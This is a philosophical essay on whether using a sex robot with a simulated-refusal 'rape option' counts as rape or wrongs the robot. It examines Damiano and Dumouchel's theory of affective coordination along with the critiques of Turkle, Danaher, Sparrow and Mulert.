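# Is raping a robot rape? Sex robots with a "rape option" and the claim that the robot is wronged

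## What is a "rape option", and what exactly is in dispute?

Sex robots are life-sized, human-shaped dolls with machinery and software that let them talk, move a little and respond to touch. Danaher's 2014 law article, *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, counts a device for sexual use as a sex robot if it has a humanoid form, can move, and has some artificial intelligence, meaning only some ability to sense its surroundings and respond to them. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (Döring, Mohseni and Walter, 2020), a review of the literature up to 2019, found 98 publications on sex robots, most of them theoretical, but very few people who used one.

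A "rape option" is a design feature that lets the user have sex with a robot while it acts out refusal, reluctance or incapacity. In 2018 the philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argued that a user who chooses this option commits rape rather than simulating it. Most writers on the subject would reject that conclusion, though they disagree about which part of it is wrong.

### Frigid Farrah

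Nearly everyone uses the example of Roxxxy, a robot that the American company TrueCompanion began to promote in 2010. It cost $9,995 in 2017, according to The Independent's *Sex robots with 'resistance setting' let men simulate rape*. Buyers of the top version could choose among several pre-programmed personalities, including "Wild Wendy", "S&M Susan" and "Young Yoko", whom the company advertised as barely 18. Another, "Frigid Farrah", was "reserved and shy". If you touched Farrah in a private area, the company wrote on its website, "more than likely, she will not be to [sic] appreciative of your advance".

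Outsiders know little else about how the setting was meant to work. Danaher called the description pretty incomplete, and nobody seems to have completed it since. Mulert (2026), in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, still could not tell whether Farrah would resist at all or only show reluctance.

The press took up the story in July 2017. Laura Bates, who founded the Everyday Sexism Project, attacked the product in The New York Times, and Timmins (2017), in *New Sex Robots with 'Frigid' Setting Allow Men to Simulate Rape*, reported her objections two days later. Rape, Bates wrote, is a violent crime and not an act of sexual passion, and it makes no more sense to offer rapists a supposedly safe outlet than to give murderers lifelike dummies that spurt blood. She also accused the makers of reproducing real women "complete with everything, except autonomy". (The setting was not new, whatever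 the headline suggested. Danaher had quoted the same sentence about Farrah from the company's website as it stood on 31 July 2014.)

TrueCompanion replied that it agreed with Bates. A representative told Timmins that the company had not programmed Roxxxy for a rape scenario, that customers were not asking for one, and that talk of rape was "pure conjecture on the part of others". According to the company, Farrah behaved as a person might on a first date, and would tell a user who moved too quickly that they had only just met. In a longer statement, printed in The Independent later that year, the company added that the setting could help people understand how to be intimate with a partner.

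This does not fully answer the charge. Someone who says on a first date that things are going too fast expects the other person to stop, and can leave if he doesn't. None of the company's statements quoted in the press describes anything that would stop a user who carried on. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics (2017), in a consultation report on sex robots, imagined mechanisms that might do this, such as a lock that opens only when the robot's program registers consent, or sensors that detect rough handling, like the tilt sensors in a pinball machine. Without something similar, Farrah's objection is a recorded line that the user can ignore. Kate Parker, a barrister who runs a charity that teaches school pupils about consent, concluded in VICE's *Why We Should Worry About the Sex Robot with a 'Resist' Function* that, whatever the makers call the setting, its effect is to withhold consent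 while appearing as human as possible.

Probably no one ever owned a Roxxxy. Döring and colleagues saw good reasons to think the robot was only an overhyped prototype, since no customer had surfaced and the company's web shop had not changed over the years. Nguyen, in *Scripting Consenting Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries*, also describes a prototype and records that the website had stopped working by November 2019. The evidence that Roxxxy was sold comes mainly from the company. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics listed it as a product on sale, but relied on TrueCompanion's website and an interview with the company's chief executive, Douglas Hines. Mulert writes as though users can select Farrah today, but cites other scholars and the press rather than an owner. Döring and colleagues seem more likely to be right, because a product on sale for most of a decade should have had at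 least one customer who could be found.

The best-known rape option in the literature, Roxxxy's, probably existed only as an advertisement. That matters less to the philosophical question than to claims about what owners of such a robot do or feel. The philosophical question concerns a kind of design, and nobody doubts that a manufacturer could build it, but Roxxxy provides no evidence about owners.

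### What sex robots can do now

Much of the information about the other robots also comes from their makers. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics took its product details from company websites unless it noted otherwise. Those details included touch sensors all over the body, displays of orgasm and, for one model, "50 automated sexual positions". The foundation did not vouch for these claims. It judged the machines to be mechanised sex dolls with limited expressiveness and minimal conversation, and none of them could walk.

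The most ambitious of these robots was Harmony, from Abyss Creations, the company that makes RealDoll silicone dolls. It cost about $15,000, and its head could turn, change expression, move its eyes and match its lips to recorded speech. Abyss launched it in 2018, and Spanish and British-Chinese firms began selling rivals the same year. Döring and colleagues described all of them as dolls with very limited artificial intelligence and interactive features.

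The picture had not changed much by November 2025, when Mulert's article appeared online, and as of 2026 no fully animated sex robot exists. Mulert describes enhanced dolls with some combination of animatronic movement, speech and an AI interface, which can simulate emotions, respond to touch or move parts of their bodies. A Berlin brothel that opened in 2024 lets clients talk to and have physical contact with such robots. The industry has also become more respectable. Futurism reported that Realbotix, the robotics brand that grew out of RealDoll, has exhibited at the CES electronics show and trades on three stock exchanges.

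Conversation is the feature with the most room to improve. Harmony's personality ran as a phone or tablet app that the owner could use with or without the doll. Makers can now replace a scripted personality with a large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots. The robot may then talk far better, though it still cannot get up and leave the room.

A rape option needs little of this equipment. Mulert distinguishes three forms of simulated non-consent. A robot can simulate incapacity, with an "asleep" or "drunk" mode; reluctance, by showing discomfort or demanding persuasion; or resistance, by screaming, kicking or trying to keep its legs closed. Incapacity is the easiest to build because the robot hardly has to do anything. Reluctance takes a few lines of speech, and Mulert puts Farrah in this category. Physical resistance would require moving limbs, and she describes it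 as something makers may sell one day.

Danaher's definition was narrower, covering only unambiguous verbal refusal and forcible resistance, partly because his was a first attempt at the subject. Mulert has a good reason for widening it. Many real rapes happen to people who are asleep, drunk or too frightened to struggle, and a definition that required a struggle would bring back an old prejudice about how a proper victim behaves.

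### Agents, patients and wrongs

The argument over these machines uses a few terms from moral philosophy. An *agent* is something that acts, but people disagree about what that requires. In a thin sense, a chess program is an agent because it selects moves in response to its opponent's. In a more demanding sense, an agent must understand what it is doing, have reasons for it and be open to blame.

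A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient even though it can't be blamed for anything, while hardly anyone thinks they can wrong a chess program by switching it off. Philosophers say that a being has *moral status* when its interests or claims matter morally for its own sake, and not just because somebody else cares about it. One commonly proposed basis for moral status is *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

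*Wronging* someone is also narrower than acting wrongly. Suppose a driver runs a red light and a cyclist has to brake so hard that she nearly falls. The driver has wronged the cyclist. She has a complaint against him, he owes her an apology, and she can decide whether to forgive him. If he runs the same light at four in the morning with nobody around, many people would say he still acted wrongly, but he owes nobody an apology.

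Immanuel Kant argued in his lectures on ethics that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer serve him violates no duty to the dog, but acts inhumanly and damages in himself the humanity he owes to other people. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics quotes this argument in its discussion of robots. Most readers now will think Kant was wrong about dogs, because dogs are sentient. That mistake doesn't undermine the form of his argument, which many critics of sex robots rely on when they say that the act is wrong but does not wrong the robot.

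Danaher and Mulert both assume that the robots they discuss are not moral patients. Danaher leaves open that robots might one day have moral status, and thinks they should then have the legal and moral protections that go with it. Döring and colleagues warn against confusing the robots on the market with the conscious, free-willed robots found in science fiction and some philosophical papers. They consider such robots far beyond current technology.

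### Three questions in one

In the 2017 debate, people used the word "rape" in different senses. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence, co-directed the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which held in its report that a sex robot can no more be raped than a soap dish can. Yet The Independent reported him as saying that a robot programmed to resist sexual advances was effectively a rape victim. The newspaper may have shortened his remarks, and he may only have meant that such a robot plays the part of a rape victim. He had also told journalists that robots have no emotions of any kind. Still, a reader of the news story would have thought the robot was a victim.

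Other commentators switched between discussing the robot and real women within a sentence or two. Norris (2017) called the robot "rape-able" in her headline, *A rape-able sex robot makes the world more dangerous for women*, but attributed the harm entirely to what the robot teaches men about women. She quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield, who argued that because a robot cannot consent, sex robots deepen the objectification of real women and girls.

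Three separate questions are in play:

- Is the act rape? This depends on what rape is, and above all on whether there must be someone whose consent is missing.
- Does the act wrong the robot? This depends on whether the robot is the kind of thing that can have a complaint.
- Is the act wrong for some other reason, such as what it does to the user's character, what it expresses about women, or what it leads to?

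Answering one of them does not settle the others. In a July 2017 column about Farrah, carried by WPSU, the anthropologist Barbara King argued that "rape" is not the correct word because today's robots are not conscious. She added that assaulting a person who has passed out or is in a coma is an entirely different matter, and is rape. On her view, the robot cannot be wronged either. But she still thought it was "all wrong" to make a passive or reluctant partner an ordinary selling point.

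Danaher agrees with King that the robot is not a victim, but disagrees with her about the word "rape". He calls penetrative sex with a robot that signals non-consent "robotic rape", stipulates that the act has no moral victim, and makes a tentative case for criminalising it. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape and representation*, also allows talk of the "rape" of a robot that is not sentient, because the act represents rape. Much of the dispute over the word is therefore about terminology, and one can accept Danaher's and Sparrow's usage without believing that the robot is wronged.

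Part of the dispute is substantive, however. In English law, rape is penetration by one party without the other's consent and without a reasonable belief in that consent. Parker assumed that a robot does not count as the other party, writing that the same private act would be a serious crime if the robot were a person. Eskens shows why this assumption needs an argument in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, which won a practical ethics prize at Oxford in 2017. Valid consent is widely thought necessary for permissible sex, which explains why sex with children or unconscious people is impermissible. Robots cannot consent either, so the same condition seems to rule out sex with any robot, even one that sounds willing.

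Unlike all of these writers, Damiano and Dumouchel answer yes to both of the first two questions, holding that the act is rape and that it violates the robot as an agent. They base their argument on the interaction between two parties when one expresses an emotion and the other responds, and on a theory of emotion that allows a robot to be one of those parties. The argument does not rely on a claim that the robot secretly suffers.

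## What is affective coordination, and can a robot take part in it?

On an ordinary view of emotion, a man who frowns at his neighbour is angry before he frowns. The anger is an event inside him that he feels directly, and other people learn of it from the frown. The frown can mislead them, because he can also frown without being angry. On this view, a robot's frown is always fake because the robot has no anger to express.

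On this view, a robot can act reluctant, but there is no one there to feel reluctance. Damiano and Dumouchel reject nearly every part of this view.

### Turkle's charge of deception

The best-known critic of emotional robots is Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who began fieldwork with robots and robotic toys in 1997. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, argued that these machines press our "Darwinian buttons". They make eye contact or follow a person's movements, and people respond as they would to a creature that cared about them. Learning how the robot works doesn't seem to weaken this response much. In one study, Turkle and her colleagues introduced children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then showed each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a computer screen. Within minutes the children were competing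 for Cog's attention again.

Turkle thinks a relationship depends on what both the human and the robot feel. Since the robot feels nothing, the human is acting out both sides. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, quote her summary: "simulated thinking may be thinking, but simulated feeling is never feeling". She added that simulated love is never love. In 2007 she had used almost the same words to summarize what people felt in the early days of artificial intelligence, a view she thought had since eroded. She has since extended the objection to companion chatbots, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023).

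Damiano and Dumouchel trace the different treatment of thinking and feeling to Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. He attributed thought to an immaterial soul. Cognitive science replaced the soul with computation, which can run on any suitable hardware, so it is easy to concede that a machine might think. Descartes treated feelings as products of the body that the mind experiences directly. The inner feeling is therefore always genuine, and only its outward expression can be true or false, depending on whether it matches the feeling. On this view, a robot has no inner feeling for its expressions to match. Damiano and Dumouchel argue that Turkle's slogan keeps this view of thought and feeling even though hardly anyone still believes in the soul.

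I think this diagnosis does more to explain why people accept the slogan than to show that it is false. Many psychologists believe that emotions are states of a living body without believing anything Descartes said about souls. To refute the slogan, Damiano and Dumouchel need a better theory of emotion, and they offer one.

### Expression first

Dumouchel and Damiano use the term *affective coordination* for a process in which two parties, through their expressions, shape each other's emotions and readiness to act. Their *Living with Robots* (2017) presents emotion as a continuum between two actors who adjust to each other in real time. The most careful statement is in a later article, *Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel 2020), which starts from a gap in game theory. Economists and biologists have models of how agents with overlapping interests coordinate their actions, but those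 models take the interests as given and leave out whom an agent wants to play with in the first place. Creatures who depend on one another as much as we do have to settle that before they can cooperate or come into conflict.

Dumouchel gave an example in an interview with Huby and Ervas (2025), *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*. Whether I like someone I have just met depends partly on whether she likes me, and whether she likes me depends partly on whether I like her. Neither of us can work out the answer alone, so the answer has to come from the exchange between us. One of us may end up liking the other more.

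Suppose a man climbs the stairs to complain about his neighbour's music.

He arrives with a set jaw and a clipped voice, probably without being aware of either. This expression starts the process. The neighbour stiffens. On this theory, his expression alters her attitude directly, without her first inferring that he is angry and then deciding how to react. Her stiffness alters his attitude in turn, and his voice rises. By now he is disposed to threaten a call to the landlord, and she to shut the door. Then she notices that he is wearing odd slippers, and laughs. He looks down and laughs too, and both of them are ready to talk about bedtimes.

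Damiano and Dumouchel hold that expression comes before emotion, whereas on the ordinary view his anger caused the jaw and the voice. In their account, the exchange of expressions is continuous and mostly below awareness, and an emotion is a moment that stands out in this exchange and results from it. The moment may stand out because the exchange has reached a stable point (the mutual hostility in the doorway), because it suddenly reverses (the laugh), or because one party still cannot work out what the other intends.

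They add that nobody can steer this process deliberately, because my intention towards you is what the process produces. If I needed an intention towards you to run it, an earlier round would have to produce that intention, and so on without end.

They compare having an emotion to being taller than someone. If John is taller than Louise, this is a property of John, but he can't have it by himself. Being sad, they say, is also a property of an individual that she can't have independently of others. It doesn't follow that another person caused her sadness or is the object of it.

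In his review of *Living with Robots*, DeLancey (2018) objects that everyone has feigned an emotion and that we even pay some people to do it. He says we know these displays are feigned because they don't fit what the person feels or how the person acts at most other times. Damiano and Dumouchel keep only the behavioural part of this test. They equate sincerity with consistency, so an expression is sincere if it marks a stable point in the relation from which the other party can safely predict what comes next. This account can explain why a charming swindler is insincere, since his later conduct gives him away. But if a man pretends to love his wife so consistently that nothing he does ever betrays him, the theory oddly seems unable to count him as pretending.

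### The temperamental jigsaw

Turkle also assumes that people who respond to robots as partners hold a false belief about them. This tendency is usually called *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits to things that aren't human, and psychologists have often treated it as a mistake typical of children. Damiano and Dumouchel think this is a misunderstanding of what people are doing.

A friend lends you his electric jigsaw and says, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" He is warning you, not claiming that the saw has moods. By calling it temperamental, he lets you know that he is worried more about your work than about his saw, and that you should handle it gently, but he leaves you to find out how. A complete list of the saw's quirks would contain more information, but it would be a description or a set of instructions, and he would no longer be trusting your judgement in the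 same way.

So the anthropomorphic remark can work between two people whether or not anyone believes that the saw has a mind. Damiano and Dumouchel extend this to how we deal with things themselves, arguing that we anthropomorphise an object when it stops being a mere instrument and we have to adjust our actions to what it does. They connect this with very young infants' capacity to coordinate with other people before they can attribute beliefs to them. On their account, anthropomorphism is "primarily a tool for interacting, not a description of the world".

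The example is a good one, but it works partly because nobody is fooled, and Turkle worries about people who may be. She describes a five-year-old, Katherine, who was confident that her Furby, a furry robotic toy, loved her back. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that anthropomorphic projections often lead to beliefs about an object's mental states, and that those beliefs may be false. They have shown that people can respond to a robot as a partner without holding a false belief, but it would take experiments to find out how many users hold one anyway.

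### One exchange, turn by turn

A *social robot* is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expressed emotion, as a partner and not only as a tool. Some engineers try to give such robots internal mechanisms modelled on human or animal emotion, which is extremely difficult. Others build only the outward display of emotion, which soon stops being convincing. Those who take the *affective loop* approach focus on the exchange between robot and user. They want the robot to express something, the user to respond with feeling, and the robot to adjust its next expression to that response, so that the user becomes steadily more involved.

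*Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) describes a current example, AffectLoop, a spoken dialogue system that runs on a robot called Misty II. The system tracks the speaker's emotional state from their words and face. It estimates an emotional state for the robot as listener, then feeds both estimates to a large language model that writes the reply.

Suppose a man tells this robot, in a flat voice and with his eyes lowered, that his landlord wants him out. The software classes his words and face as dejected. It combines this with its estimate of the robot's own state, and the robot says a short sympathetic sentence with a matching movement, perhaps tilting its head down.

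The man had expected small talk. The robot's sentence and movement make him more willing to go on, and he says, louder, that he has lived there for eleven years. This new expression shifts the estimate of his state from dejection towards anger. The estimate for the robot also changes, since its last reply is now part of the exchange. The robot then acknowledges that the landlord's decision seems unfair, and raises its head.

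He snorts, and his shoulders drop. He is now ready to ask what he should do, which he wasn't when he sat down. The robot's next reply is also different from the one it would have given if he had stayed dejected. Each side's expression has changed what the other will do next. Damiano and Dumouchel would identify his anger in the second round as an emotion because the exchange changed direction at that point, without needing to ask whether the robot felt sorry for him.

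Users gave AffectLoop higher ratings, especially for empathy and satisfaction. In the logs, the speaker and robot were more closely aligned emotionally, and recovery from distress was stronger. The developers call these results preliminary. Other robots run a much faster version of the loop using only the face. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), a survey, describes Emo, a robotic face with 26 actuators that can predict and imitate a person's expressions, including smiles, within 840 milliseconds.

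There is also some evidence that a machine's expressions change what people do, not only how they rate it. In *Spook the Machine* (2026), researchers varied how emotionally a machine reacted in a game where players tried to frighten it. The more expressive version moved from calm assessment to pleading as the attempts grew scarier. After a rejected attempt, its players waited a median of 70 seconds before trying again, compared with 64 seconds for the other players. They also kept playing until they had reached higher scores. The differences are modest, and the researchers found that emotional expression changed the process of the interaction but not its products. The pleading also didn't make players stop sooner, which is consistent with the theory of affective coordination, since the theory doesn't imply that an expression of fear must produce sympathy.

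### Narrow, rigid and genuine

Damiano and Dumouchel prefer to ask whether a robot can coordinate affectively with a human, rather than whether it has emotions. They think some robots can, but that researchers have to ask again for each machine and each setting. Critics sometimes suppose they claim more than this. They don't deny that robots are objects, or that designers borrow from puppetry. Asked whether machines can have emotions in the ordinary sense, they answer "probably not", and Dumouchel said more bluntly in 2025 that robots don't have emotions and don't get angry.

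They also concede that the coordination is narrow and rigid. Current robots have few expressions and can do few things, so the exchange has far less range than one between two people, or between a person and a dog. Dumouchel's favourite example is Paro, a robotic baby seal used in hospitals and with elderly people. A dog chases sticks and watches flies, and its owner can share these interests, but Paro "has no world", so a person and Paro have nothing to attend to together. He describes Paro as close to a glorified teddy bear. He calls the relation one of pure sociality and doesn't think it is necessarily good for people.

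Even so, he and Damiano hold that affective coordination with robots can be genuine. They see it as different in kind from human coordination, rather than a lesser degree of it, and they likewise object to treating artificial intelligence as a greater degree of human intelligence.

To support this, they use two tests for a *synthetic model*, a working system built to study a natural process. Biologists, for example, build artificial cells to study living ones. The first test is whether the model reproduces the natural system's behaviour, whatever mechanism the model uses. The second is whether it reproduces the system's organisation, meaning the mechanism that generates the behaviour according to the relevant scientific theory. A model can pass either test in part.

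If emotions are private inner events, social robots have little or none of the mechanism behind them, which is supposed to lie in the body or brain, though they reproduce some emotional behaviour well enough to draw people in. If emotions arise in coordination, the mechanism is the exchange of expressions by which two parties settle what each is disposed to do. A robot that keeps up its side of this exchange reproduces some of the behaviour and some of the mechanism, so it partly passes both tests, even though its internal machinery is nothing like ours.

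The robots are the same in both cases, and only the theory of emotion differs. Damiano and Dumouchel acknowledge that the results depend on which concept of emotion is used. The tests are therefore not independent evidence for their theory, though they show what follows from it.

Affective coordination is supposed to be mutual, yet Damiano and Dumouchel write that these exchanges change the user's disposition to act and only "sometimes" the robot's, depending on the machine. *Toward Affective Interactions*, which develops a similar account based on bodily movement, expects the artificial partner to have its own action readiness that responds to the situation. AffectLoop arguably has a thin version of this, because its estimate of the robot's state helps determine the next reply. A doll that plays a recorded protest whenever someone touches it may well affect the user, but nothing he expresses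 changes what the doll is disposed to do.

Ruth, a 72-year-old in a nursing home whose son had broken off contact with her, came to see Paro as being as depressed as she was. She stroked it, told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you", and stroked it again, which comforted her too. Paro's sensors can tell gentle stroking from rough, and its programmed states change accordingly, so it was at least possible for the two to affect each other in a loop. Turkle, who also described the scene in the London Review of Books (2006), was certain that Paro had understood nothing. Damiano and Dumouchel could agree and still count the scene as affective coordination, provided that Paro's responses helped to bring about the change in Ruth. If she would have said the same things to a cushion, Turkle's description fits better, because Ruth was supplying both sides of the exchange.

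### Fear with nobody there

The hardest problem for the theory is that people have emotions when they are alone. DeLancey lists being terrified by a flood, delighted by a shiny rock on a beach, sad that a beloved tree has fallen and angry at a cow that has trampled the flowers. He calls the problem obvious and complains that *Living with Robots* never addresses it.

He also argues that emotions could not coordinate people if they existed only between them. Suppose I see Tom, who is furious, and Steve, who is happy, each alone and unaware of me. I will approach them differently because of how each man felt before any exchange began. I think the comparison with height raises the same problem. John is taller than Louise because each has a height, and they would have those heights even if they had never met.

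Two passages in *Emotions in Relation* can serve as a reply to DeLancey, although neither was written as one. The first is that an emotion need not have another person as its cause or target. A widow who weeps in an empty house is still part of a long process that involved her husband and goes on involving her family and friends. This is plausible for grief, but much less so for a man running from a flood. Damiano and Dumouchel say that an emotion always belongs to a process involving at least two agents, and he doesn't seem to be in one unless his whole social life counts.

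In the other passage, they accept that their definition doesn't match everyday use. Under it, some of what we ordinarily call emotions won't count as emotions, and some moments we have no name for will. They regard this as a strength, since physicists also made progress without deferring to common sense about motion.

A science may redefine "emotion" to mean a salient moment of coordination, but the man running from the flood still feels terrible, and we need a word for that state. "Feeling" will do. Turkle's slogan was about feeling, so she could be right that a robot feels nothing even if it takes part in affective coordination exactly as Damiano and Dumouchel describe. A later chapter by Damiano and Dumouchel, *Are Robotic Bodies (Part of) Social Bodies?*, calls the debate over whether interactions with robots are simulated or authentic sterile. It may be sterile for an engineer who wants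 to know whether a robot will hold a patient's attention, but it is harder to dismiss when the question is whether anyone was harmed.

Dumouchel and Damiano had written that living with emotive robots would be more or less like a relationship with a pet, or like a child's with a stuffed animal. DeLancey argues that we owe a dog some moral respect partly because it can have emotions. If having an emotion only means being one party to an affective relation, and a stuffed animal can be a party too, then we owe the stuffed animal respect as well. In a 2020 article, Dumouchel and Damiano gave a partial answer. They classed stuffed toys with comfort food, as things that regulate our emotions, and reserved the term "affective agents" for things that can take part in the exchange. This excludes stuffed toys, but it doesn't explain why we should owe anything to a machine that adjusts its expressions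 to ours. In the same article they wrote that the challenge posed by social robots does not lie in robots' rights.

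## How does the argument conclude that raping a robot is rape?

In 2018, two years before they set robots' rights aside, Damiano and Dumouchel wrote that a person can violate a robot. The claim takes up five sentences near the end of their article on anthropomorphism. They planned the article together, but Damiano was responsible for the final form of the subsection that contains the claim. It is one of the boldest conclusions in the literature on sex robots, but nobody seems to have published a reply to it.

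### The five sentences

Damiano and Dumouchel argue, from the point of view of affective coordination, that a sex robot with a rape option invites its user to commit rape *tout court*, or plain and simple, rather than to simulate it. Their reason is that the act has a social context, even if one party is human and the other a robot. They add that users tend to perceive social robots as interlocutors and to recognise them as a new category of "inter-actors", meaning parties to a social interaction, whatever their inner life, with whom people can have social relationships. If so, they conclude, "raping a robot is still rape, the violation of an agent", even if the robot does not react as a human would.

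Step by step, the argument seems to be this:

1. Users tend to take social robots as a new category of inter-actor.
2. A user and a robot that he takes in this way can have a genuine social relationship, though a limited one.
3. A user who chooses the rape option therefore acts in a social context.
4. Forcing sex on any party to a social relationship is rape, and violates that party.
5. So a user who chooses the rape option commits rape and violates the robot.

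The last line is the *violation claim*. Damiano and Dumouchel never state the fourth line, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A man who plays cards with a robot also acts in a social context, so something has to explain why the context makes one act rape but not the other.

The concluding sentence begins "If that is the case". Here "that" most naturally refers to the previous sentence, about users who recognise robots as inter-actors and can form relationships with them. If experiments showed that users treat sex robots much as they treat washing machines, Damiano and Dumouchel's argument would fail. They don't seem to expect this result. Their remark about rape *tout court*, three sentences earlier, has no "if" in it, and they cite research that they think supports the point about users.

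Even someone who accepts Damiano and Dumouchel's theory of emotion might doubt that the rape option fits it. In affective coordination, each side's expressions alter what the other is disposed to do. A robot in the "asleep" mode that Mulert describes expresses nothing, so there is no exchange. Sex with a sleeping woman is rape whether or not there is an exchange. Damiano and Dumouchel could answer that an owner who has talked to his robot for months has a relationship with it that continues while it "sleeps". But a client who uses a robot for the first time in a brothel has no such history with it.

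### The gap between perception and violation

The argument starts from how users see the robot and ends with a claim about what a user does to it. But what someone does can differ from what he believes he is doing. Suppose a poacher shoots at a scarecrow at dusk because he mistakes it for the gamekeeper. He hasn't shot anyone, although his mistake reveals a lot about him and a court might convict him of attempted murder.

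Most owners of sex robots know that they bought a machine, so they don't make this mistake. Damiano and Dumouchel insist on this themselves, because they think people can respond to a robot as a partner without any false belief about it. But if a user can respond this way without believing that someone is there, his response is poor evidence that anyone is.

Rape between humans doesn't depend on how the rapist sees his victim. Some rapists regard a woman as a thing, but what they do is still rape because of facts about her. If a robot's moral standing depended on how its user saw it, the same act would be rape when done by a lonely man who had grown fond of the robot, but not when done by a more callous man who saw it as an appliance.

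Damiano and Dumouchel can avoid this result by relying on what users tend to do. A banknote is money because people generally accept it, even if one sceptic insists it is only paper. Perhaps a social robot is likewise a partner because people generally treat it as one, whatever a particular owner thinks. This better version of the argument explains how a robot could acquire a social role, but not how it could be wronged. A ship, for example, has a name and a crew who call it "she", but nobody wrongs the ship by scrapping it.

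Calling the robot an "agent" doesn't fill the gap in the argument, at least in the article's sense of the word, which covers anything whose behaviour is to some extent determined by itself. When a car breaks down at the worst moment, its owner may cry, "It does it on purpose!" According to Damiano and Dumouchel, she doesn't believe that the car has intentions. The breakdown has "agentified" the car, because she can no longer explain what it does by her own purposes and has to explain it by something about the car.

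A stalled car passes this test for being an agent, yet its owner does not violate it by kicking the tyre. For the argument to work, either "agent" must mean something more in the passage about rape, or an agent in this thin sense must have some further feature that makes violation possible. The article provides neither a richer meaning nor a further feature. Dumouchel was responsible for the section about the car and Damiano for the one about rape, which may be why the section about rape relies more on the word.

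### What does the user violate?

There are at least three ways to understand the violation claim, and the wording gives some support to each.

On the plainest reading, the user wrongs the robot. Damiano and Dumouchel call the act the violation of an agent, and the agent can only be the robot, because in the same sentence they discuss how "the artificial agent" reacts. But they never say what the robot loses. A human victim of rape loses control over her own body and usually suffers terribly, and their theory attributes nothing comparable to the robot.

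Alternatively, the user might violate a relationship. This would fit the paper's relational view of emotion and explain why it cites the social context as the reason the act is rape. But a wrong done to a relationship is normally a wrong to someone in it. A woman who reads her husband's diary betrays the trust between them, and he can reproach her for it. In a relationship between a man and a robot, if the robot has no complaint, only the man who committed the act could have one.

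Or the user might perform the practice of rape, whoever or whatever is on the receiving end. Someone who secretly takes back a move against a chess program has cheated, and it would be odd to say that he only simulated cheating. He has broken the rules of the game he was playing, yet the program has nothing to forgive. Damiano and Dumouchel do speak of the "proposed practice" when they say that the user engages in rape *tout court*. If rape is like cheating in this respect, they can say that the act is real and not pretended without finding a victim. (It may well not be like cheating, since rape seems to require a person who doesn't consent.)

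The reading on which the robot is wronged best fits their final sentence, and it is the literal meaning of the violation claim. The premises better support the reading about a practice, because they concern what the user is engaged in, and none is about what the act is like for the robot or what anyone owes it.

### The charge of "fake rape"

A second argument comes just before the five sentences, in a subsection Dumouchel was responsible for. It answers Turkle and others who object that social robots deceive people about their feelings. Damiano and Dumouchel complain that these critics condemn every social robot for the same reason and so miss the differences that matter.

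Damiano and Dumouchel compare a project to build robotic companions that help autistic children develop social skills with a company's sex robot that has a rape option. A critic of deception can say that both robots' feelings are fake. Damiano and Dumouchel agree that the illusion of being cared for raises some issues for the autistic children. They think the criticism works less well against the sex robot, because if everything about the robot is fake, then so is the rape, and someone will ask what is wrong with it when it doesn't hurt anyone.

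The developers of the video game *No Mercy* have argued like this. The game, which Mulert describes as a self-proclaimed incest and rape simulator, appeared on Steam in March 2025. After a public outcry and bans in Australia, Canada and the UK, the developers published an open letter comparing it to rape role-play between consenting partners. They wrote that during sex, people should do what they want "as long as they don't harm anyone".

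However, the inference from "the rape is fake" to "the act is acceptable" assumes that a fake rape harms nobody and that only harm can make an act wrong. A critic of deceptive robots can reject both assumptions. The New Statesman (2017) comment on Frigid Farrah granted that raping a robot is "of course preferable to raping a woman", but still condemned the setting because it presents violating a woman's "No" as sexually fulfilling. Mulert treats the use of such robots as simulation throughout and concludes that it is always impermissible, even for a man who lives and dies alone on a desert island.

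Sparrow even treats the fact that the rape isn't real as a reason for concern. In *Robots rape and representation* he imagines a robot that shouts "Stop raping me" and struggles. He argues that nobody would design such a robot unless the scene referred to rape in some way, and that because raping a robot is impossible, the scene can only refer to the rape of a woman. He published this the year before Damiano and Dumouchel's article, so they could have considered it.

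Sparrow also denies that the user has a sexual relationship with anyone. He writes that sex is a relation and that a non-sentient robot is never "someone", so sex with a robot is strictly speaking masturbation with a robot. Mulert describes a person acting out a fantasy alone. Both therefore reject the premise that the act takes place in a human–robot social context, but they still condemn the act.

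Dumouchel's worry has some basis, though. Sparrow concedes that if robots don't suffer and the user is only masturbating, it is quite difficult to say what is wrong without also condemning many other fantasies and sex aids. The complaint about deception doesn't help here. A man who buys a robot so that he can ignore its refusals probably doesn't believe that it loves him, and if he did, his being deceived would not be the worst part. Damiano and Dumouchel are right that Turkle's objection doesn't identify what is special about the rape option. But she can add a second objection without deciding that the rape is real.

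Saying that the rape is real would also be a weak reply to the developers of *No Mercy*, because the women in a video game are not robots in Dumouchel's sense. He told Huby and Ervas in 2025 that by robots he means physical objects that move in space and can transform their environment, and that these are entirely different from a phone app. If the only good answer to "it doesn't hurt anyone" were that the victim is a robotic partner, critics of the game would have no good answer.

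The contrast with the autistic children doesn't depend on a robotic victim either, since both sides of it concern human beings. Damiano and Dumouchel write that the children's robots are meant to empower vulnerable people, whereas the effect of the rape option is to encourage rape and make it "banal and meaningless". The second claim is a prediction about how people will behave, and they offer no evidence for it.

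### What changed in 2020

*Emotions in Relation*, the 2020 article, uses the rape option again for a similar purpose. Damiano and Dumouchel now call it an "extreme case" of entertainment robots that encourage users to be violent towards them. They repeat that people who dismiss all social robots as fakes must regard this violence as simulated, since it can't be more real than the suffering. Their charge is stronger than in 2018, when they wrote that an emphasis on fake rape "may" lead people to defend the practice. They now argue that the blanket condemnation of social robots gives the practice an implicit legitimacy that the critics can't refute.

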